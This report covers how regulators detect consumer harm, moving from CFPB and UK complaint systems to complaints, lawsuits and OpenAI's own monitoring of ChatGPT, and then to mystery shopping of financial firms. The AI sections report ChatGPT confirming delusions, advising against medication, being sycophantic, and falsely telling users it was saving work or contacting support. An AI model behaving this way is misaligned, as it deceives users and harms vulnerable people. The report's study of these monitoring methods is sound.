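The CFPB has taken complaints directly from the public since 2011. It sends most of them to the company complained about within a day. The company normally has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs longer, and chooses a category for the result, such as "closed with monetary relief" or "closed with explanation". Before adding a complaint to its public database, the CFPB checks that the customer had dealings with the company and merges duplicates (Dou and Roh, *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*). For more than a decade, people could also choose to publish their own account.

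In Banking Exchange's *Valley of consumer gripes*, a former CFPB investigator said that the agency's supervisors use its complaint database to set the scope of their examinations, but that the agency rarely starts an enforcement action because of a complaint. Jacobs (2026) writes in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* that he also drew on the published accounts repeatedly as a data reporter at ProPublica, because people's frustrations often pointed to larger trends.

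Research on the database has mostly studied how customers react to complaints, which is only indirect evidence of whether complaints predict misconduct. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, found that banks under CFPB supervision lost uninsured deposits after customers complained about them, and offered higher interest rates in response. The loss was larger when the complaints concerned bank accounts. Dou and Roh examined mortgages. According to a summary of their results, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (2020), business first fell in 2014, a year after the CFPB released the data, and fell more for banks that had more severe complaints. Depositors and borrowers evidently found the complaints informative. But customers can avoid a bank that has done nothing wrong, and neither study compares complaints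 with violations that examiners later found. A better test would measure how well one year's complaints identify the firms where examiners find violations the next year.

The Trump administration tried to fire about 1,500 of the CFPB's 1,700 employees in spring 2025, but a federal judge blocked it, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Congress then cut the agency's funding nearly in half, according to Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown*. Complaints rose from 352,400 in 2019 to more than 6.6 million in 2025, or about 3,900 that year for each of the 1,700 employees.

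Credit reporting complaints made up 88% of the 2025 total. In June 2026 the CFPB said it could not rely on the data to represent the market. It blamed credit repair companies, which charge people to dispute entries on their credit reports, as well as social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints for people. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, thinks the rise in complaints reflects real errors in credit reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

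Some evidence supports each view. The three big credit reporting agencies said they had closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a correction or some other non-financial remedy, so many complaints led to some change. But companies used that category inconsistently, and removing an entry does not prove it was wrong. Complaints about subjects other than credit reporting also grew, from roughly 200,000 in 2019 to about 830,000, so credit reporting cannot explain the whole increase.

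In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints in the database, arguing that they were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. It still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies, and it has moved the accounts it had already published to its freedom of information library. According to Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, 15 coded fields remain public, including the product, the issue and the company. Journalists and researchers can still use these to count problems that the CFPB has a code for, but they can no longer read new accounts, where they were most likely to find problems that have no code.

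### Correcting for who complains

Publicity brings in more complaints even when firms' behavior hasn't changed. Complaints to the CFPB about bank accounts spiked in early 2025, after it announced several enforcement cases. Supervisors can check when the events took place and whether the share of complaints upheld has fallen. If most of the new complaints are valid but concern old sales, the publicity has uncovered past harm, which still matters for redress but is weak evidence about current sales.

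Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers in return for a share of it, have a more mixed effect. They brought about 80% of the PPI complaints that reached the ombudsman in 2014/15, and have since moved into motor finance. The National Audit Office estimated that they took between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the PPI compensation paid from April 2011 to November 2015. It pointed out that they encourage claims from people who would not otherwise have claimed, but take money from those who would have complained anyway. The companies also make the free text of complaints harder to use, because a thousand letters from one template contain the company's wording rather than each customer's own observations. An analyst can tag these complaints and study them separately.

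Regulators can also try to discourage bad claims. Thomas urged the ombudsman to pass evidence of baseless or badly prepared cases to the claims regulator, which could impose fines. The CFPB now requires third parties to disclose their involvement and makes people with online accounts verify an email address and a mobile number. Since February 2026 it has also warned people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed the error with the reporting agency, according to NCLC's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). Each of these steps may also deter some honest complainants, and the CFPB will find it hard to tell how many because people who give up halfway never submit a complaint.

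People who never complain are the hardest to correct for. The UK ombudsman spent £330,000 raising awareness in 2014/15, partly on campaigns for groups that seldom complain, such as younger consumers. In the United States, a Yale analysis of 110,000 complaints suggested that the CFPB might need to do more outreach in areas with the highest foreclosure risk (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Study Suggests CFPB Pay More Attention to At-Risk Consumers*). Once a regulator knows about a harm, it can make firms write to everyone affected, or enrol them in a compensation scheme automatically, as the FCA did for some buyers of interest rate hedging products. Neither step helps with a harm that is still unknown, which somebody has to look for in the cases of customers who have not complained.

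Firms can also distort the figures by how they label complaints. The CFPB leaves complaints out of its public database when a company labels them as suspected fraud by the consumer. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints with this label, and a single credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of them. That agency may have attracted more fraud than its two large rivals, but it seems more likely that it used the label more freely. In 2026 the CFPB issued a new manual to make companies use the categories consistently.

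A manual won't help much if a firm wants its complaints to look unfounded. In the UK, the FCA can punish bad handling, and in 2015 it fined Lloyds Banking Group £117 million for failing to treat PPI complainants fairly. The ombudsman also decides cases afresh, so a firm that wrongly rejects complaints will keep losing there. But the ombudsman only gets complaints from customers who persist. To check the rest, a supervisor can take a random sample of the complaints a firm has rejected, read the files and decide them again.

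## Reading user complaints and reactions to AI systems

A British bank customer can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman, but someone harmed by an AI system often has no such obvious route. In March 2025 a woman in Utah told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a number to call. Her complaint appears in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, a Gizmodo article based on records the site requested from the FTC.

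### Where complaints about AI end up

Complaints about AI systems collect in four places, and each record has different gaps.

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own data | Conversations, ratings, messages to support, amount of use | What happens to users afterwards; access for outsiders |
| Complaints to consumer agencies | Accounts by users and relatives in their own words | Verification; amount of use |
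| Lawsuits | Long transcripts and the background to a case | People who do not sue; amount of use |
| Incident databases | News reports about many different systems | Harm that never reaches the news; amount of use |

The FTC keeps complaints in a database that it shares with other law enforcement agencies, and uses them to decide what to investigate, but does not reply to each one. In 2025 the database held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT, which ranged from trouble cancelling a subscription to feeding advice that made a puppy sick. Some complaints are hard to categorize because they cover several problems at once. In one from FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a customer accuses OpenAI of losing months of their work, ignoring privacy settings and keeping data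 it claimed to have deleted.

Developers have few legal duties to report harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but its definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law applies to only a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents.

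### How the chatbot delusion cases came to light

In spring 2025, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises, including "spiritual delusions", that seemed to follow long conversations with ChatGPT. Rolling Stone wrote about them in May and the New York Times reported similar cases in June, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Many of these crises had lasted for weeks, so the sycophantic GPT-4o update of late April could not fully explain them. By August, posts about "AI psychosis" had gone viral, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

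The FTC had received similar accounts before the press reports. Besides the complaint from Utah, it had one from a user in Virginia who described weeks of conversation with ChatGPT about assassination plots. When the user asked whether the plots were real, ChatGPT either said yes or gave a poetic answer that sounded like yes. A user in Washington State complained that ChatGPT had spent nearly an hour confirming that they were not hallucinating, then taken it back. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the FTC that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia.

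Seven unverified complaints are too few to trigger any statistical alarm. But someone who read just the complaints from Utah, Virginia and Washington State at the end of April 2025 could have described the problem, in which a user loses touch with reality over a long conversation and the chatbot confirms the false beliefs. OpenAI could then have searched its users' conversations for it.

Lawsuits provided more detail. PolitiFact, drawing on court records and transcripts from his family, reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework help in September 2024 and later confided in it. He died by suicide, and his family sued OpenAI in August 2025. Transcripts like these show how a conversation changed over months, which a short complaint cannot. In November, the Associated Press reported seven more lawsuits, on behalf of six adults and a teenager,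 four of whom had died by suicide.

Governments sued later, Florida in June 2026 and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also reports dozens of private suits. Eight more American states sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, and that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

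A supervisor should not treat the eight state lawsuits as eight separate signals, because the states coordinated them, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages word for word, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The same caution applies when claims companies write complaints from a template. Lawsuits also come late, as the states sued 19 months after the mother in Utah complained, and their allegations still have to be proved.

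### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often these problems appear in ChatGPT conversations.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

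ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people (Windows Central, *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*). Some people show signs of more than one problem and are counted in more than one row.

OpenAI warns that small changes in method can alter these numbers considerably. Its detection system can't catch most of the real cases without also producing some false alarms, and when a problem is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the users flagged. If a detector flags seven users in 10,000 and wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000, about five of the seven are false alarms. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in such conversations also disagreed at times, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

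The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of them will mention these problems to ChatGPT. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow users over time.

OpenAI also measured how often its model's replies fell short of its own standards. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut such replies by 65% both in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about self-harm. Seven months after the complaint from Utah, OpenAI added what it described as new tests to its standard testing of future models, covering emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

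### The exposure problem

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The number of reported incidents depends on exposure, how often a use causes harm, and what share of that harm people report. If use triples, harm per use halves, and people become twice as likely to report harm, reported incidents triple (3 × ½ × 2) even though the product has become safer.

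Driverless cars allow a rare check on incident databases, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and their annual mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also used each series to sort months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", and the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may be due to scope, since the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising.

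The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody publishes a measure of chatbot use comparable to miles driven for cars, so Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations Americans have with chatbots to seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's 0.15% estimate with figures on ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of web traffic to AI services and the proportion of its users who are American. They then estimated in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

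| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations that went wrong | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

On these figures, the share of bad conversations fell while their number rose by 1.6 million. A developer who looked only at the share would see progress and miss the increase that a public health agency would see.

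The totals are probably much too high. The researchers estimated the share of conversations that went wrong from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI says error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use. They also assumed that the 0.15% estimate, from October 2025, held for two years and for every chatbot. The improvement per conversation is more believable, because OpenAI separately found fewer bad replies about self-harm in real conversations. The researchers gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 32% probability that the data were too uncertain to classify.

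Their search of the AI Incident Database shows how misleading a count can be without such care. They found two matching cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the count rose partly because the company had published that estimate.

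### The goblins

A developer knows how many replies its model has written, so it can calculate real rates. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which calculating rates helped to find a cause.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher there had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's replies and asked colleagues to include those words. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not find the cause.

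When GPT-5.4 arrived in March 2026, the creatures became more common still. Gizmodo reports that some users said "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI split the mentions by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality wrote 2.5% of all replies but accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Compared with all other replies, the ratio is:

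(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often in Nerdy replies as in other replies. The calculation is the same as for the disproportionality ratio for financial complaints, but OpenAI knew how many replies each personality had written, so its ratio compares how often the behaviour occurred.

Because of this ratio, OpenAI examined the reward signal that had encouraged the Nerdy style during training. OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the signal favoured those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As goblins became more common in Nerdy replies during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other replies. Some of the model's own goblin-filled text also ended up in later training data.

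OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool. Removing only the group with the high ratio would have missed a fault that had already spread to the others.

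This case was easy in one respect, because a computer can count the word "goblin", whereas no single word marks a reply that encourages a delusion. Even so, someone had to notice the word before anyone counted it.

### Detecting harm from users' reactions

Most users who get a bad answer do not write to anyone, but many react to it in the conversation. They repeat the question, get annoyed or become discouraged. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used such reactions to search for faults that nobody had listed:

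1. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it to use their data to improve its models.
2. AI judges, which are language models that read conversations, looked for signs that the user's mood had worsened.
3. The judges considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. They described the fault, quoted the evidence and gave it a severity score from 0 to 7.
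4. Models grouped the descriptions to find common themes.

One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that automates spreadsheet tasks, to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might have thought the answer reasonable.

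In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it could not do. The user waited hours before it admitted this. In April 2025, at least nine months before Sheahan published the study, a user in Pennsylvania had complained to the FTC about a very similar fault. ChatGPT had falsely told this user, who had dangerously high blood pressure, that it had saved their writing and was contacting human support every hour.

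ChatGPT was roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Checking these conversations is therefore useful, but it can miss most violations. For example, if mood worsened in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and ChatGPT broke the rules in 4% of those and 2% of the rest, judges who examined only the 1,000 would find 40 violations and miss 180. Sheahan does not explain who identified the violations behind the "twice as likely" result. If AI judges did, they may have been more inclined to blame ChatGPT when the user was upset.

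OpenAI tested the judges on a collection of real and staged conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, the oldest of the three. The better judges found more of the real faults without raising too many false alarms, and their severity scores were closer to the experts'. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year earlier, was not good enough for this work.

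The judges also found differences between models that people already knew about, such as GPT-5 being less warm but more truthful than GPT-4o. This is reassuring, but it only tests whether the method can find known differences, and the method is meant to find unknown ones. The published results for GPT-5.1 list improvements in honesty, correctness and conversational flow but do not mention goblins, probably because an occasional mention of goblins rarely upsets anyone.

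### Who the method misses

The method, like the thumbs-up ratings that misled OpenAI over GPT-4o, cannot easily detect harm that users enjoy. A Florida user told the FTC that conversations with ChatGPT had felt like deep emotional intimacy and spiritual mentorship, and that the distress began when the user realised the experience was artificial. Until then the conversations may have looked happy. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users had not noticed, but in conversations where the user's mood had already worsened.

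Mood can also mislead in the other direction. After OpenAI abruptly withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, one user complained to the FTC of shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and another said the new model had less empathy. A judge that went by mood alone would blame the new model, and could not tell whether these users had lost something that helped them or had become dependent on GPT-4o.

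People outside the conversation are even harder to protect. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because the user's increasingly intense pleas for money looked like emotional distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", and a scammer who showed no sign of distress would not have triggered the search.

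OpenAI also excluded users whose settings kept their conversations out of its data. If people with sensitive problems are more likely to choose those settings, the method will miss some of the most serious cases. The method also gets little information from users who close the app without comment. A random sample of conversations would include happy and silent users, but not people who opted out or never used the system.

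### Collecting reports on purpose

Relatives noticed some of the delusion cases when the users did not. Dai and colleagues propose a way to collect such reports systematically, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences, someone combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action the organiser decided on beforehand. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body can run the scheme. For ChatGPT, the organiser could also invite users' friends and family to report.

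Incident databases collect news about many systems, and bug bounties usually deal with bugs one at a time. Aggregated reporting would instead combine many small experiences of one system. In one example, a hospital collects clinicians' comments on software that writes up their appointments. If the comments show that the software tends to make mistakes about medicines patients take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the developer.

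Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI reacted so differently to two problems in 2025 partly because users' reports were combined for one and not the other. Complaints about the sycophantic update spread on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how many people had the same experience, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The Reddit posts about delusions read as individual stories. The researchers recognise that delusions were also harder to fix, since OpenAI could not solve the problem by restoring an old model, and this may be the better explanation. They also write that OpenAI had published nothing that explicitly addressed the delusions, but its October 2025 post did, five months after the Rolling Stone article.

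Reporting schemes can fail because people don't know about them or don't bother to use them, or because organised groups flood them with reports. A developer that runs its own scheme can ignore or hide the results, and schemes run by outside bodies often run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped drivers check their pay, no longer exists.

### Testing whether one group reports too often

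An analyst can check whether any group of people appears unusually often in user reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The test requires each group's share of the system's users. If a group makes up 10% of users and 17.5% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

The group may just be more willing to report, so the analyst has to assume a limit on how much more. Suppose the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as users in general. Then its risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If it could file up to twice as many, the same data are no longer evidence of extra risk.

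The test can run after every new report, which helps a supervisor who wants an early warning. In one version, an imaginary gambler for each group starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that offer no profit on average unless the group is over-represented by more than the chosen factor. With 29 groups and an accepted 10% risk of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its gambler reaches $290. A gambler with no advantage has at most a one in 290 chance of reaching that amount, however long the betting lasts.

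The researchers ran the test retrospectively on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a factor of 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports and before studies identified young men as the most affected group. The test showed who was most at risk, but the researchers had selected only reports that mentioned myocarditis, which doctors had first suspected from individual cases.

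A second trial used real mortgage decisions from three large American lenders and simulated complaints from rejected applicants. With a factor of 1.2, the betting version needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who was assumed to complain. With a factor of 1.8, it needed between 4,600 and 16,400. Even 400 is far more than the seven complaints about delusions that reached the FTC.

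A chatbot developer could apply the test to other groups too, such as users of one language, one model version or one personality setting. An outside body that collected its own reports could do the same only if the developer told it how many people were in each group.

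## Mystery shopping of financial firms

In mystery shopping, trained people pose as customers and record what the firm says and does. A regulator can then examine sales that no customer would have complained about, whereas complaints and users' reactions reveal a harm only if somebody notices that something is wrong.

Mystery shopping also gives the regulator a record of what advisers say, which firms seldom keep. A sales file contains what the adviser wrote down, which may be different. The FCA's *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'*, a section of its rulebook, explains that the FCA poses as customers because it is very difficult to establish afterwards what a firm told a genuine customer. The FCA, or a market research firm working for it, may record calls and meetings, and the FCA may use the recordings in supervision and enforcement. It can examine one practice across many firms, sometimes telling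 them the topic beforehand, or a single firm whose practices concern it.

### How to run an exercise

Mazer, Gine and Martinez (2015), in *Mystery Shopping for Financial Services*, describe a procedure that grew out of exercises in seven countries, including Ghana, Mexico and Peru. Combined with the practice of British regulators, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a question, such as whether staff explain the total cost of a loan. Complaints can suggest one. Malawi's central bank sent shoppers to motor insurers in 2014 because complaints about them had risen the year before.
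2. Write customer profiles. Each combines the shopper's real traits, such as income and borrowing history, with assumed ones, such as the purpose of the loan. In Ghana, some shoppers mentioned that they had already visited other lenders, while others just said they needed money and asked for help.
3. Draw the sample. Ghana had more than 500 microfinance companies alone, so the researchers picked business centres in three cities, walked the area within two kilometres of each to list every provider, and assigned visits at random.
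4. Train the shoppers with role play and pilot visits. They learn to let the salesperson lead, because an early question would hide whether staff would have volunteered the answer.
5. Record each visit, and have a supervisor help the shopper fill in a questionnaire afterwards. It separates facts that staff volunteered from those they gave on request, and facts they explained from those they merely mentioned.
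6. Score the recordings and documents against the rules, and describe in plain words anything else that looks wrong.
7. Give firms their results, and send shoppers again after they have made changes.

The central bank of the Philippines used mystery shopping to measure the effect of new rules on loan disclosure, which required staff to quote the effective interest rate. It ran 150 visits just before the rules changed and another 150 a year later. The rules helped, but staff still omitted the rate in most visits, quoting it in 31% of them, up from 19% before the change.

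Regulators can learn more from mystery shopping if they also ask each firm for a list of everything it could have sold. Mexican banks have to offer a basic account with low fees. Shoppers who wanted a simple account for everyday use made 54 visits, and staff offered them the basic account in two. A sales file probably wouldn't show this, because it records only the product each customer chose.

Asking the staff would not have worked either. In Peru, 74% of sales staff said they volunteered all the information about a product. But shoppers looking for savings accounts heard about 6 of 18 key facts on average, and staff volunteered less than a quarter of those facts.

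### The 2013 review of bank advice

In 2012 the FSA sent mystery shoppers to six large banks and building societies to ask for investment advice. The FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) describes the design in enough detail for others to copy it.

GfK, a market research company, recruited volunteers from its panel without telling them that the regulator was the client. It excluded people with more than £150,000 in assets, because a bank might refer them to its service for wealthier customers, and people with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, because a good adviser might tell them to repay it instead of investing. Each shopper had £30,000 to £40,000 to invest. In 90% of visits the shopper wanted to invest for at least five years, and in the rest for three or four years.

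Shoppers answered questions from their own circumstances, without a script. They recorded every meeting and went as far as they could without buying anything. No shopper visited the same firm twice or completed more than two shops. FSA staff then judged 231 shops from the recordings and paperwork.

| Finding | Share of shops |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable advice | 11% |
| Adviser gathered too little information to ensure the advice was suitable | 15% |
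| Unacceptable disclosure | 42% |
| Written report misleading, or silent about disadvantages | 17% |

The 11% depends heavily on the FSA's mix of scenarios. In about 23 visits, the shopper wanted the money back within three or four years. Most of these visits led to unsuitable advice, so they produced at least 12 of the roughly 25 unsuitable recommendations. The rate in the longer-term scenario was therefore at most about 7%. The FSA used the short-term scenario sparingly because a good adviser would probably not recommend an investment, leaving nothing to assess. If it had used the two scenarios equally, the overall rate would have been far higher. The results of two exercises are therefore comparable only if the shoppers asked for the same things.

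The results for individual firms are also less certain than the overall result. The FSA found that the level of poor advice varied significantly between the six firms, but it averaged only 38 shops per firm. If a firm gave unsuitable advice in four of 38 shops, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsuitable advice would run from about 4% to 24%. A sample of that size is enough to identify a firm with a serious problem, but not to rank the six firms.

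The recordings were most useful where they contradicted the paperwork. One shopper said she wanted to invest for three years, then spend the money on a holiday. The adviser wrote in his or her report that she wanted to invest for "at least five years". Another adviser explained that the bank's system would probably suggest a cautious investment if he entered a five-year term. He entered 20 years instead and told the customer she could take the money out after three. Someone checking only the files would have seen long-term investments sold to customers who wanted them. The FSA was concerned that staff handling complaints would rely on the same false records.

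The firms agreed to retrain advisers, strengthen their controls and review past sales, with an independent third party carrying out or overseeing the work. The FSA also began an enforcement investigation into one of the firms.

### Bad advice before any loss

The review contributed to a £12.4 million fine for Santander UK in March 2014. According to the FCA's *Santander UK fined £12.4m for widespread investment advice failings*, mystery shopping and a separate review of wealth management uncovered the problems. Between 2010 and 2012, the bank's advisers dealt with about 295,000 customers, who invested around £7 billion.

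The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) shows why other methods would have had difficulty detecting the poor advice. Customers had made few complaints about these sales, and the bank's own monitoring had identified little harm. Most stock markets had risen since the start of 2010, so even a customer with an unsuitable investment had probably made money. But the regulator's shoppers received clearly suitable advice in only 63% of visits. One adviser claimed the bank's recommendations were "backed by the regulator". Another called commission irrelevant and said the customer would not be paying any, although it was 7.75% on one of the products. Mystery shopping can reveal such faults early because assessors judge the advice itself and don't have to wait for a market to fall.

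Santander already had similar evidence from 66 mystery shops that it paid an outside company to carry out in 2011 and 2012. The bank treated each bad visit as one adviser's failure, and so missed the fault in its sales process. It retrained or disciplined advisers who did badly, and stopped some from advising, but it never added up the results for senior managers. The totals would have shown them that advice was suitable in 65% of visits, close to the regulator's figure. Nine of the shops took place after the bank had introduced a new questionnaire about customers' attitude to risk, and they showed little improvement.

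### Commission in 122 motor finance visits

Car dealers often arrange the buyer's loan, and the lender pays them commission. For the FCA's *Our work on motor finance* (2019), shoppers approached 122 dealers and other brokers, and the FCA counted how many disclosed during the visit that they might receive commission. The intervals below are calculated from those counts.

| Type of broker | Disclosed commission | Share | 95% interval |
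|---|---|---|---|
| Franchised dealers | 1 of 37 | 3% | 0.5% to 14% |
| Independent dealers | 4 of 60 | 7% | 3% to 16% |
| Car supermarkets | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4% to 40% |
| Online brokers | 4 of 11 | 36% | 15% to 65% |
| All | 11 of 122 | 9% | 5% to 15% |

These intervals would be right for a random sample, but the FCA describes its sample as small and biased towards independent dealers. The overall figure depends on the mix of firms. If franchised dealers arranged 70% of loans, independents 20% and the other two types 5% each (invented shares), it would be about 6%. The main finding, that firms usually did not disclose commission, is more reliable than the exact percentage. Even the online brokers disclosed it in well under half of visits, so on these results the overall figure would be well under half for any mix of the four types.

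Another limitation is that shoppers left before finalising a loan. The FCA's rules require brokers to disclose relevant commission in good time before the customer enters an agreement, so dealers who had not disclosed it when the shopper left might still have done so later. The 9% is therefore the share of dealers who disclosed commission at the first visit, which may differ from the share who complied with the rule. The FCA doubted that later disclosure would give customers enough time to realise they might negotiate the finance as well as the price of the car. Some of the dealers who did disclose commission put the information where a customer was unlikely to notice it.

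The shoppers also could not find out how much commission cost customers, because each saw only one quote and could not tell what the same dealer would have charged under a different commission arrangement. The FCA had to estimate that cost from lenders' records.

### Does shopping discover harms or confirm them?

British regulators have mostly used mystery shoppers to check for risks they already knew about. In an earlier exercise, the FSA tested whether mortgage firms handed over two compulsory documents at the right time, and the firms failed in 45 of 82 tests, according to MPA's *Mystery shopping highlights disclosure document failings*. The bank advice review followed the FSA's 2011 guidance on assessing customers' attitude to risk. Earlier reviews had also found similar problems with investment advice, according to the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *More transparency needed to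 break the cycle of bank misselling says Panel* (2013).

The FSA also used mystery shopping too rarely to discover much by accident. In 2010 its chief executive promised more of it, but Investment Week's *FSA breaks mystery shopper promises* reports, citing a freedom of information request, that the FSA did none for at least 18 months from March that year. Before the bank advice review, it had last published mystery shopping results in 2008, on payment protection insurance.

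Academic researchers have found more surprising things with a similar method, the audit study, in which they vary what the customer says or owns and see how the advice changes. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports on visits to financial advisers by trained auditors posing as clients with different portfolios. The project eventually covered more than 450 visits in Boston and New York, according to Schoar (2025). Some auditors presented portfolios with 30% invested in sectors that had recently done well, and advisers tended to encourage them to chase past returns. Advisers also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. The FSA's shoppers could not have shown advisers making a good portfolio worse, because they asked about investing a lump sum rather than presenting an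 existing portfolio.

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) studied life insurance advice in India. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance is also a form of saving. Term insurance combined with a savings account could be worth over six times as much there as a whole life policy. Yet when auditors described needs that term insurance would meet, agents gave the right advice in only 9% of 60 pilot visits.

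The researchers then randomly varied both the product that suited the customer and the one she said she preferred. Agents responded as much to a customer's mistaken preference as to her needs, even when the more suitable product would have paid them a higher commission. A regulator who blamed bad advice entirely on commission would not have predicted this. Random assignment rules out other explanations, such as customers with mistaken beliefs also having different needs.

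From July 2010, a new rule required agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, whose value depended on the stock market. Agents were much less likely to recommend it in visits just after the change than in visits just before. They instead recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. Agents could therefore obey the rule without giving better advice. This evidence, from the 2013 draft, is weaker than the randomised results because something else may have changed that summer. In the published version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) add that agents seemed to aim for the largest possible premiums, which would also increase their commission.

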